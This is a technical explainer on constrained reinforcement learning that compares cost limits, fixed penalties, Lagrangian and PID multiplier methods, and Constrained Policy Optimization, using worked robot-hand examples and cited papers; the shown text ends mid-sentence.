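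Later authors nevertheless treat the limit of 25 as part of the benchmark. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "native cost limit" of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and compares rewards only among methods that meet it. A shared limit helps here because algorithms with different limits would be solving different problems.

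The same limit permits violations on a different share of steps when the episode length changes. In *OmniPiano*, Schubert's sonata D845 takes 1,000 steps in the simulator and Chopin's *Winter Wind* takes 314. With an Event cost, a limit of 25 would permit violations on 2.5% of the steps in the Schubert and 8% in the Chopin.

Even with equal lengths, some authors reject using the same limit for all tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes limits as typically task-specific, set so that the constraint is neither too loose nor too tight. As evidence, it reports a trial with a limit of 20 on six tasks. On Goal, three of the four methods earned a return of 23 or more. On Push none reached 2, and on Button the returns ran from −2.7 to 2.6, so the results hardly distinguished the methods. Returns on different tasks aren't on a common scale,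 so the contrast with Goal is weaker evidence than it looks, but a test in which every method does badly is of little use for ranking them. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, likewise treats the limit as a setting that makes a task easier or harder.

These are good reasons for choosing a benchmark's limit, but they have nothing to do with safety. A limit that researchers raise until the task becomes solvable reflects what current algorithms can do, not how many collisions anyone should accept.

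*SB-TRPO* makes this criticism directly. It accepts positive limits for costs such as battery use and wear, which are tolerable as long as they stay low on average. For catastrophic failures, it argues that no amount is acceptable and that using a positive limit confuses the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm.

*SB-TRPO* also tested existing algorithms with a cost limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, they became much less safe, roughly in line with the new limit, without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, again with a clear loss of safety. The paper promotes a competing method, but this comparison seems fair because it compares the older algorithms only with themselves. The results suggest that a generous limit can make algorithms less safe even on tasks that don't need it.

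### Severity, timing and circumstances

An indicator cost doesn't measure how severe a violation is, so neither does its average. A cost in degrees beyond the allowed range does, but a limit on its sum still permits a few severe violations in place of many mild ones. With a limit of 25, a policy may hold the finger at 10.1 degrees for 250 steps or swing it to 20 degrees for two steps.

The sum also discards the timing of violations within an episode. Twenty-five separate one-step twitches and one continuous 25-step violation have the same total, but a tendon has time to recover only between the separate twitches.

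The average also does not show the circumstances in which violations happen. Suppose the ball drops to the far left in one episode of forty, and the hand can reach it only by keeping the forefinger splayed throughout the episode. A policy that is safe in all other episodes then behaves like the rare policy in the table, and its compliance depends on how often the ball drops to the far left. If the hand is deployed where this happens in one episode of four, the same policy averages 250 violations per episode, ten times its limit. The steady policy would still comply, because it commits 25 violations per episode wherever the ball lands.

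## Why not subtract a penalty from the reward?

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to put the cost into the reward. The designer picks a penalty weight w and trains the agent on

r − w·c

Subtracting w times an indicator cost from the reward takes away w points for every step the finger is out of range. The learner maximises J_R(π) − w·J_C(π), with no limit on J_C(π).

### The case for a fixed weight

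Subtracting a penalty from the reward leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any algorithm can work on it unchanged. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in deep learning but acknowledge their practical advantages: a single objective, standard training code and little extra computation per step.

A suitable weight can also give the same answer as the constraint. The three policies in the earlier example have penalised scores of 800 − 60w, 700 − 20w and 500. The 700-reward policy, which is the best single policy under a limit of 25, scores highest for every weight between 2.5 and 10. In any CMDP with finitely many states and actions and at least one feasible policy, some solution of the constrained problem also maximises the penalised objective at a suitable weight. This property is called *strong duality*.

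For failures that must never happen, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove something stronger. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The system is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Rewards are bounded, and the same discount applies to rewards and penalty.
- The system starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever. These states form the *viability kernel*. A finger at 9 degrees that is swinging outwards too fast to stop before 10 is outside the kernel, although it hasn't broken the rule yet.
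- Once outside the kernel, the system fails within some fixed number of steps, T.

Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for any penalty above it, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Strong duality guarantees only that at least one of the optimal policies has these properties. In theory, penalties far above the threshold do no harm, because a safe policy never incurs them.

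For a system that moves in steps, the threshold is

p* = [R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_out is the largest reward for a step taken outside the kernel, R_leave the largest for a step that ends outside it, and R_stay the smallest for a step that ends inside. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel. The first term bounds what an agent could collect on its way to failure. The division by γ^T makes up for discounting, since the penalty may arrive T steps late. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, these penalties are large enough:

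| Discount factor γ | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13 | 177 |
| 0.9 | 23 | about 420,000 |

The penalty must therefore be very large when the learner discounts future rewards heavily and failure develops slowly. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable instead of the failure itself.

The penalty needed to keep a system safe also depends on the reward. In one simulation, a satellite failed if it crashed or drifted out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for reaching its intended orbit, any positive penalty kept it safe. When it earned 1 per step for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on a path that ended in failure.

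The theorem shows that using a large penalty can be formally justified, but it assumes that the learner finds an exact optimum. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether it holds for neural networks, where changing the estimated value of unsafe states also shifts the estimates for safe ones. They also warn that very large penalties can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned.

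### Two actions and a limit of 0.3

The guarantee fails once the limit is positive, as an example with two actions shows. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B at every step. A's reward and cost are both 1, B's are both 0, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.3. If the agent plays A with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best it can do within the limit is to play A 30% of the time.

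With a penalty, the average score per step is

p − wp = p(1 − w)

For any weight below 1, the best p is 1, so the agent always plays A and its cost is more than three times the limit. For any weight above 1, the best p is 0, and the agent gives up all the reward. At exactly 1, the score is zero for every p. The right mixture is optimal, but so are "always A" and "always B", and a gradient method would stay wherever it started because the gradient is zero.

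The critical weight is 1 whether the limit is 0.3 or 0.03, so it does not depend on the limit. Massiani and colleagues reach the same conclusions with a similar two-action example and consider penalties alone "ill-suited" to tasks that allow some risk.

A problem with a penalty subtracted from the reward is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. A policy that randomises between actions can be optimal only if those actions have exactly the same value under the penalised reward.

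*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial case. An agent has to monitor two regions with a neutral zone between them. From the zone it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the zone. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the zone. Flipping a coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

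Suppose we replace the two requirements with fixed rewards for time in each region, and a step in the zone earns 1. If a step in either region earns more than 1, the agent should go to the better region and stay there forever. If both earn less than 1, it should alternate between the zone and a region, which leaves too little time in the regions to meet both requirements. The coin-flip policy is optimal only if both regions earn exactly 1 per step, and then so is every other policy. An agent with a memory wouldn't need the coin, since it could repeat a cycle of one step in the zone, two in one region, one in the zone and two in the other. But no fixed rewards would single out that schedule either.

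How much this matters depends on how far the cost jumps at the critical weight. With the three policies above, a weight just under 2.5 gives a cost of 60 and one just over it gives 20, so a designer can't get exactly 25. But the policy with a cost of 20 has a reward of 700, less than 2% below the best mixture's 712.5. Large tasks usually offer many small trades between reward and cost, so their jumps are probably modest.

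A different problem arises when policies may not randomise. Suppose a fourth policy has a reward of 590 and a cost of 10, and the limit is 10. It is the best single feasible policy, but no weight gives it the highest score, because the 700-reward policy scores higher at weights below 11 and the 500-reward policy scores higher at weights above 9. Ramirez and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of weighted sums. In non-convex problems, which include most neural network training, a weighted sum can miss the constrained solution at every weight, and a designer can't tell in advance whether it will without knowing the trade-off curve around the limit.

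### Searching for the weight

Ray and colleagues object on more practical grounds that no one can work out the correct weight from a safety requirement and check it before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The right weight depends on how much reward a violation brings, and therefore on how the environment responds to actions, which the designer usually doesn't know. It also depends on the units of the reward. If all the rewards double, the weight has to double too, while a limit of 2.5% of steps stays the same.

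Roy and colleagues tested how much harder the search becomes with more rules. Their agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a green tile in an arena, which ended the episode, and small additional rewards for getting closer. It had to obey up to three of the five rules already described: look at the marker (90% of the time), keep out of lava (99%) and avoid running out of energy (99%). They tried seven weights for each rule, between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward. For every combination of weights, they trained an agent for 3 million steps and evaluated it on 1,000 episodes.

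| Rules | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All runs met the rule, and many also navigated well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 runs met both rules and navigated well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | No run met all the rules and navigated well |

The search with three rules took about a billion training steps and produced nothing usable.

The two successful runs with two rules used the weight pairs (0.1, 2) and (0.25, 1), while the pairs (0.1, 1) and (0.25, 2) failed. Either the good weights form a narrow band, or luck played a large part, which is possible with only one run per combination. A finer grid might also have found a solution for three rules. Constrained agents had trouble with several rules too. With five rules, they trained for 10 million steps, more than three times as long, and still needed the extra requirement to reach the goal. The experiment is good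 evidence that a grid search scales badly, but weaker evidence that constraints would have solved the same three-rule task with the same amount of training.

The search is much easier with a single rule. Raising the weight never raises the cost of the optimal policy, so a designer can try a weight, check whether the cost is over or under the limit, and halve the remaining range each time. Ramirez and colleagues did this for a classification network that could use at most half of its parameters. They needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target, two to find a range and five to narrow it. That is practical for a small network. With three rules, the weights affect one another, so the designer can't search for each in turn. Methods that adjust the weights during training try to avoid these repeated runs.

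### Ending an episode to avoid the penalty

A penalty also changes what an agent gains by continuing an episode. Suppose the robot hand earns 0.6 at every step while it holds the ball, and dropping the ball ends the episode. So far, the agent has learned to hold the ball only with the forefinger splayed. With a penalty weight of 0.5, each step is still worth 0.1, so holding on is better than dropping the ball. With a weight of 1, each step is worth −0.4, so another 100 steps would lose 40 points, while dropping the ball would avoid that loss. The agent can then learn to drop the ball, which satisfies the finger rule but fails the task.

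Bonuses have the opposite effect, which is why Roy and colleagues advise against flipping a cost's sign to make it a bonus. Suppose the designer gives 0.5 for every step with the finger in range, and bringing the ball to its target earns 10 and ends the episode. Waiting for 100 steps with the finger in range earns 50, so the agent does better by delaying the delivery.

An agent may even seek out failure if the reward for carrying on is low enough. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near edge. Suppose that crossing the shelf takes 5 units, a fall lasts 1 unit, and discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit. By their formula, a robot at the near edge will drive off unless the penalty for hitting the ground exceeds about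 4.4 points. If the fall lasts 3 units, the penalty has to exceed 39.

A fixed penalty favours short episodes because they leave less time for violations, and every violation avoided improves the score. A limit on the summed cost also favours short episodes, but only until the policy meets the limit.

### What a limit adds

A designer who replaces the penalty weight with a limit still has to choose a number, and the choice can be just as arbitrary, as with the popular limit of 25. But a tester can check a limit on the rate of violations by counting them, whereas nobody knows how many violations a weight of 2 permits until they have trained an agent with it.

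Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stating a limit improves accountability. Lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1.5 looks like routine tuning, even if it relaxes the rule as much as raising the limit from 1% to 5% would. Anyone who reads the specification can see the change of limit. This is a good argument for stating a limit, but it doesn't settle which algorithm to use, because a team can publish a limit, tune a fixed weight until the policy meets it, and report the measured violation rate. Roy and colleagues judged their penalised agents against stated rates in this way.

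In his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) recommends constraints as the default. He acknowledges that training takes longer because the weights have to adapt, and that an indicator may not capture every kind of behaviour. In his experience, designers save more time by redesigning the reward less often than they lose to the longer training. That seems plausible given the grid search, though it is his judgement rather than a measured result.

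A fixed penalty is better when the designer has a preference rather than a requirement, or when there is no clear threshold, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. It also suits harms with a known price. If every step out of range causes two cents of wear and the reward is in money, the penalty weight should be two cents. A limit could then make the agent spend more on avoiding wear than the wear costs, or let it cause wear that would have been cheap to avoid.

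The case for a constraint over a penalty is less clear for rules that must never be broken. Ramirez and colleagues want constraints for all non-negotiable requirements, but by the theorem on safe value functions, a large enough penalty is equivalent to the constraint when the limit is zero. The two positions are compatible because Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalise only the violation of a constraint, and with a limit of zero, any indicator cost is a violation. The theoretical case against a fixed weight is therefore strongest for rules that allow a stated, positive rate of violations, as most benchmark rules do.

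## How do Lagrangian methods use the cost?

A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, during training. It raises λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers λ while the cost is below it.

### Two alternating updates

The method combines reward, cost and limit in one function, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Lagrangian methods maximize L over policies and minimize it over λ ≥ 0. If a policy is over its limit, the bracket is positive, so L falls without bound as λ grows. If the policy is within its limit, the minimum of L is J_R(π), reached at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum therefore solves the CMDP.

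To look for it, the program alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the reward r − λc, with λ held fixed.
2. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)), where η is a small learning rate.

With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and η = 0.01, λ goes up by 0.15. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would reward violations. If there are several costs, each has its own multiplier.

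### What the program estimates from a batch

The second step needs only J_C, which the program estimates by averaging the total cost of recent episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses only the worst recent episodes instead. It uses measured costs rather than a neural network's predictions so that prediction errors don't distort λ.

The first step also requires working out which actions led to the cost. To do this, most programs train a *critic*, a second neural network that predicts how much reward will follow from a state. Comparing this prediction with the reward that followed an action gives the advantage A_R. A separate cost critic gives the cost advantage A_C in the same way. A single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed, so *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and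 Abbeel, 2020) uses two.

The program can then weigh each action by

A = (A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't change which policy is best, but it keeps the updates from growing with λ. Suppose splaying the forefinger has a reward advantage of 2, because it helps with the catch, and a cost advantage of 1. The combined advantage is 0.5 at λ = 1, so the action becomes more likely, and −0.25 at λ = 3, so it becomes less likely.

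PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm that takes several steps on the same batch. To avoid moving too far from the policy that collected the data, PPO computes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds. The policy then gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% more probable in one round. Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost terms separately before combining them. A program can also combine the advantages first and clip once.

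Lagrangian versions of many algorithms exist because little else in the learner has to change. The method does not necessarily make an unsafe algorithm safe, as even a very small example shows, although the OmniSafe software library's documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, describes it as doing so.

### Two actions and a moving multiplier

In the earlier example with two actions, A brings a reward and a cost of 1, B brings neither, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.3. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the learner finds the best policy for the current λ before each update.

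While λ is below 1, the best policy always plays A. Its cost is 1, so each update adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07. After 15 updates λ is 1.05, and the best policy always plays B. The cost is now 0, so each update subtracts 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Two updates later λ is 0.99, and the policy switches back to A. From round 16 onwards, the same ten rounds repeat:

| Round | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
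|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Policy | B | B | A | B | B | B | A | B | B | A |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(At exactly 1.00 the two actions score the same, and the table assumes that the learner picks B.)

The average cost over the ten rounds is exactly 0.3, but no single round has a cost of 0.3. Stopping training after round 25 gives a policy with more than three times the permitted cost, and stopping one round earlier gives a policy that earns no reward. A smaller η narrows the swings of λ around 1, but the policy still jumps between A and B.

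The first 15 rounds also affect the average cost for a long time. As long as λ never hits zero, it equals η times the sum of the excesses so far, so the average cost after N rounds is 0.3 + λ/(ηN). That gives 0.40 after 100 rounds and 0.31 after 1,000.

Real learners don't find the best policy between updates, which makes the swings larger. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard Lagrangian method on their monitoring task, in which an agent has to divide its time between regions. The multiplier for one region crossed 1 after about 382,000 updates, but the policy switched only after about 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do. During that delay, the multiplier kept growing and the agent kept missing its requirement.

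The final policy needs a separate test, because an average cost at the limit over training doesn't show that the final policy satisfies the constraint.

### What the theory promises

For a fixed multiplier λ, let D(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian L over all policies. D(λ) is at least the best feasible return, because L for the best feasible policy is at least that policy's return. The updates of λ lower D, and any difference between the minimum of D and the best feasible return is the *duality gap*.

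In the two-action example, counting reward per step, D(λ) is 1 − 0.7λ below λ = 1 and 0.3λ above it. Its minimum, at λ = 1, is 0.3. The best feasible reward is also 0.3, so the duality gap is zero. The gap is zero only because policies can randomise. If the agent had to choose between always A and always B, the best feasible reward would be 0 and the gap would be 0.3.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is also zero for CMDPs with continuous states and actions. The proof describes a policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected reward and cost are averages weighted by these shares, and any blend of two policies' shares belongs to some policy. The constrained problem is therefore linear in the shares, even though it is not linear in the policy.

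The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy stay strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). No policy can meet Slater's condition when the limit on a non-negative cost is zero. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), Lagrangian methods were too unstable at that limit to earn a reasonable reward.

The theorem also assumes that the learner can choose any policy at all. For a neural network that can approximate every policy to within ε, Paternain and colleagues show that the optimum of the dual problem falls short of the best feasible return by at most

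(B_R + λ*B_C) · ε / (1 − γ)

where B_R and B_C are the largest possible reward and cost per step and λ* is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. If all three are 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the shortfall is at most 2, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. But Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use only output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A network like that can't represent a policy that either splays the finger fully or keeps it straight, with nothing in between.

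Most importantly, the convergence theorem bounds only D(λ), so it doesn't guarantee anything about the last policy, although their abstract claims convergence to the optimal solution. In the table above, D never exceeds the optimum of 0.3 by more than 0.021, while the policies have a cost of either 0 or 1. The same four researchers described this problem explicitly two years later, in the paper by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. The learner approaches the policy that maximises L at the best multiplier if there is only one, but if the solution has to randomise, several policies maximise L, and most of them may be infeasible.

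Calvo-Fullana and colleagues discuss two ways around this. One is to save the policies from many rounds and pick one at random for each episode. Picking from rounds 16 to 25 would give an average cost of exactly 0.3. With neural networks, this means storing many copies, since averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

They propose instead to give the policy λ as an additional input, train it on many values of λ, and keep updating λ after training. In their test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Such an agent still exceeds its limit for a while and makes up for it later, which seems fine for battery use but bad for collisions.

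The duality gap can also be positive when the designer is uncertain how the environment behaves and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive gap in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The gap becomes zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

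### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues observed that costs in most Safety Gym environments oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. They explain this with control theory, the study of how to hold a quantity such as a room's temperature at a target. The standard update adds up past excesses, which engineers call *integral control*, and this is prone to oscillation when used on its own.

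The two-action example shows why. Suppose the learner changes the probability p of playing A gradually, at a rate of k(1 − λ), while λ changes at a rate of η(p − 0.3). Writing p′ for the rate at which p changes and p″ for the rate at which p′ changes,

p″ = −kη(p − 0.3)

This is the equation of a frictionless spring, so p oscillates around 0.3 forever if we ignore the bounds on p and λ. In other problems, the curvature of the reward and cost can damp the oscillation somewhat, but here both are linear.

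PID control, which stands for proportional, integral and derivative, computes λ from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

- Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. This *proportional* term responds at once and disappears when the cost reaches the limit.
- I is the running sum of the excesses, never less than zero. This *integral* term is the standard method. It is still needed, because it is the only one that can keep λ positive while the cost sits at its limit.
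- ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. This *derivative* term raises λ when the cost is climbing, even if it is still under the limit.

Suppose the limit is 25, the last cost was 25 and the running sum is 100. With K_I = 0.01 and K_P = K_D = 0.05, λ develops as follows:

| Cost | Δ | I | ∂ | λ, integral only | λ, PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 110 | 10 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
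| 45 | 20 | 130 | 10 | 1.30 | 2.80 |
| 35 | 10 | 140 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| 25 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 20 | −5 | 135 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.10 |

The integral-only multiplier peaks after the cost has started to fall and is still near its peak when the cost is below the limit. The PID multiplier peaks at the same time as the cost. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds −kK_P·p′, which acts as friction and makes p settle at 0.3. A learner that changes its policy gradually can therefore find the right mixture.

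In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional term damped most of the oscillations. Raising the learning rate of the standard method also removed the oscillations, but then λ jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With the proportional term, reward stayed fairly high over a wide range of learning rates. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

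The gains K_P, K_I and K_D still depend on the units of the reward, just as a fixed penalty weight does. To address this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With this rescaling, training on one task went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Other researchers have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and standard multipliers, even after "significant tuning efforts". Keswani and colleagues tested both kinds of multiplier with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, under a cost limit of 25. The standard multiplier gave average costs of 24 and 14 on two speed-limit tasks, while PID gave 40 and 45. With SAC instead of TD3, PID met the limit on both tasks. PID's gains probably have to be tuned for the learning algorithm as well as the task.

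### Recent work on stability

Keeping the Lagrange multiplier λ stable remains an open problem. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) found that results are highly sensitive to λ.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) extends PID control in two ways. The method starts with a target equal to the current cost and tightens it smoothly to the real limit, so that λ doesn't shoot up at the beginning. It also keeps a running estimate of changes in the cost that λ doesn't account for, such as those caused by noise or by the policy learning something new, and corrects λ for them.

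With PPO on a task where a racing car drives to a goal, the cost was over its limit for 81% of training with the standard multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with the proposed method. The spread between runs was about 20 percentage points for each. With TD3 the figures were 75%, 73% and 71%, so the proposed method does not always help much.

Zhang and colleagues' tests only partly support their claim that the method avoids tuning by trial and error. Raising one of the remaining gains from 0.01 to 1 increased the share of training over the limit from 20% to 70%, which was still lower than PID's 79% in that comparison. Much of the improvement also comes from the gradual target, since removing it raised the share from 33% to 65%.

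An older remedy is the *augmented Lagrangian*, which also subtracts (κ/2)(J_C − d)² from L, for some positive number κ. In the two-action example, the best p for a given λ is then 0.3 + (1 − λ)/κ, when this lies between 0 and 1. The policy therefore changes smoothly as λ passes 1, instead of jumping from A to B, and at λ = 1 the right mixture, p = 0.3, is the only optimum. The gradient of the extra term acts like adding κ(J_C − d) to λ, so it closely resembles the proportional term in PID.

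*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) uses this term because multipliers often oscillate in algorithms that learn from stored data. In the paper's own tests, the method it proposes met the limits on every task.

### Several rules at once

A multiplier keeps growing as long as its constraint is violated, which can harm training. Roy and colleagues showed this by training an agent for 7.5 million steps with an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and then replacing it with a feasible one. The multiplier rose throughout the first phase, the critic's errors became very large, and performance collapsed.

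Their solution is to make the weights of the reward and all K rules add up to 1. The program adjusts a number z_k for each rule and converts it with a *softmax*:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀, and a₀ is an extra number that represents the reward in the formula. One rule can still dominate, but no weight can exceed 1. With this change, the multiplier and the critic's errors stayed bounded in the same test. For a single cost, dividing by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, also gives weights that add up to 1.

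When there are many rules, normalisation can make the reward's weight too small. If a₀ = 0 and the agent breaks five rules, each with z = 3, the reward's weight is 1/(1 + 5e³), or about 1%, so the agent learns almost nothing about its task. This fits the earlier result that agents under all five rules learned to navigate only when success was added as a sixth requirement.

Success is rare early in training, so Roy and colleagues also used the success requirement's multiplier to weight the ordinary reward, which includes small amounts for getting closer to the goal. The reward's weight is the larger of λ₀ and this multiplier. They call this a *bootstrap constraint*. If the success requirement also has z = 3, the reward's weight rises from about 1% to about 17%.

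Agents with the bootstrap constraint improved much faster than agents with the plain success requirement, and by 10 million steps they solved the task while satisfying all five rules. On the larger and rougher map, an agent trained the same way satisfied four rules and reached its goals, though it needed up to 50 million steps.

Roy and colleagues explain that the additional incentive lets the agent pass through infeasible policies on its way to better feasible ones.

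## How does Constrained Policy Optimization use the cost?

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) computes a new Lagrange multiplier in every round, whereas a multiplier carried over from one round to the next can lag behind the cost. CPO predicts how a change to the policy would affect the cost, then picks the change that adds the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to satisfy the constraint, not just the last one.

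### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

The surest way to find out what a new policy costs is to run it, but that means committing any violations it causes. CPO estimates the cost from episodes of the current policy, π_k. The estimate relies on the cost advantage A_C(s, a) of each action a in state s, measured against π_k's average action. For any other policy π,

J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

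This is exact if the average covers the states π visits and the actions it takes there. Dividing by 1 − γ turns the per-step average into a discounted sum.

The recorded batch contains only states that π_k visited, so CPO averages over those states instead, while still using the new policy's action probabilities. Achiam and colleagues call the result a *surrogate* for the true cost, and CPO requires

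J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

If the current cost is 20, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's actions may have an average cost advantage of at most 0.05.

The surrogate ignores the fact that a new policy also reaches different states. Suppose the robot hand reaches to the left in 10% of episodes, and 10% of those times it also splays its forefinger, at a cost of 1. Without discounting, the expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If both probabilities rise, the surrogate comes out too low:

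| Both probabilities rise from 10% to | Surrogate cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.012 | 0.0121 |
| 14.5% | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The surrogate adds the effects of reaching left more often and splaying more often. It leaves out the effect of the extra splaying during the extra reaches, which hardly matters for a small policy change but dominates for a large one.

### The trust region

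CPO therefore considers only policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by the *KL divergence*, which in a state s is

Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s) / π_k(a|s))

where the sum runs over all actions. The divergence is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The trust region contains the policies whose average divergence, over the states in the batch, is at most some small number δ.

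Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01. With two possible actions, this lets the policy raise one action's probability from 10% to about 14.5%, or from 50% to about 57%. Because δ limits only the average, the policy can change much more in a rarely visited state.

The trust region comes from an earlier algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which maximises the average reward advantage within it. CPO adds the cost constraint, so each round poses this problem:

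maximise E[A_R(s, a)], subject to surrogate cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ

### Computing the update

Solving this problem exactly would take too long for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Since the steps are small, CPO replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

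maximise gᵀx, subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the reward, b is the gradient of the cost, and c is the current excess, J_C(π_k) − d. The matrix H describes how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy's behaviour. When the problem has a solution, it has the form

x = τH⁻¹(g − λb)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the cost and τ scales the step to fit the trust region. With a single cost, a formula gives both numbers directly. Inverting H would be impractical for a large network, so CPO approximates the products it needs with an iterative method called conjugate gradients.

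A policy with only two parameters shows how the cost gradient bends the update. Suppose the first parameter splays the forefinger and the second tightens the grip of the other fingers. Per unit, splaying adds 4 to the reward and 10 to the cost, while gripping adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost. So g = (4, 3) and b = (10, 0). Let H be the identity matrix and δ = 0.5, which makes the trust region a circle of radius 1. With a limit of 25, CPO proposes these steps:

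| Current cost | Step (splay, grip) | λ | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | +5.0 | 23 |
| 19 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.175 | +4.8 | 25 |
| 25 | (0, 1) | 0.4 | +3.0 | 25 |
| 33 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | −1.4 | 25 |
| 40 | (−1, 0) | none | −4.0 | 30 |

At a cost of 15, the best step for the reward stays within the limit, so the cost has no influence. At 19, that step would raise the cost to 27, which is over the limit, so CPO shifts the step towards changing the grip. At 25, the multiplier of 0.4 exactly cancels the reward for splaying, so only the grip changes. At 33, CPO gives up some reward to bring the cost back to the limit.

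At 40, no step within the circle reaches 25, because one step can lower the cost by at most 10. CPO then uses a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

This is also the limit of the ordinary steps, which approach (−1, 0) as the current cost rises towards 35.

Finally, a *line search* checks the proposed step, since the linear and quadratic approximations may be inaccurate. If the surrogate cost or the KL divergence is too high on the recorded batch, the program shortens the step and checks again. This check doesn't run any new episodes, so it can't detect errors in the surrogate itself.

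### A guarantee with a very large margin

If a round solves the problem with the surrogate and the trust region exactly, the true cost of the next policy is at most

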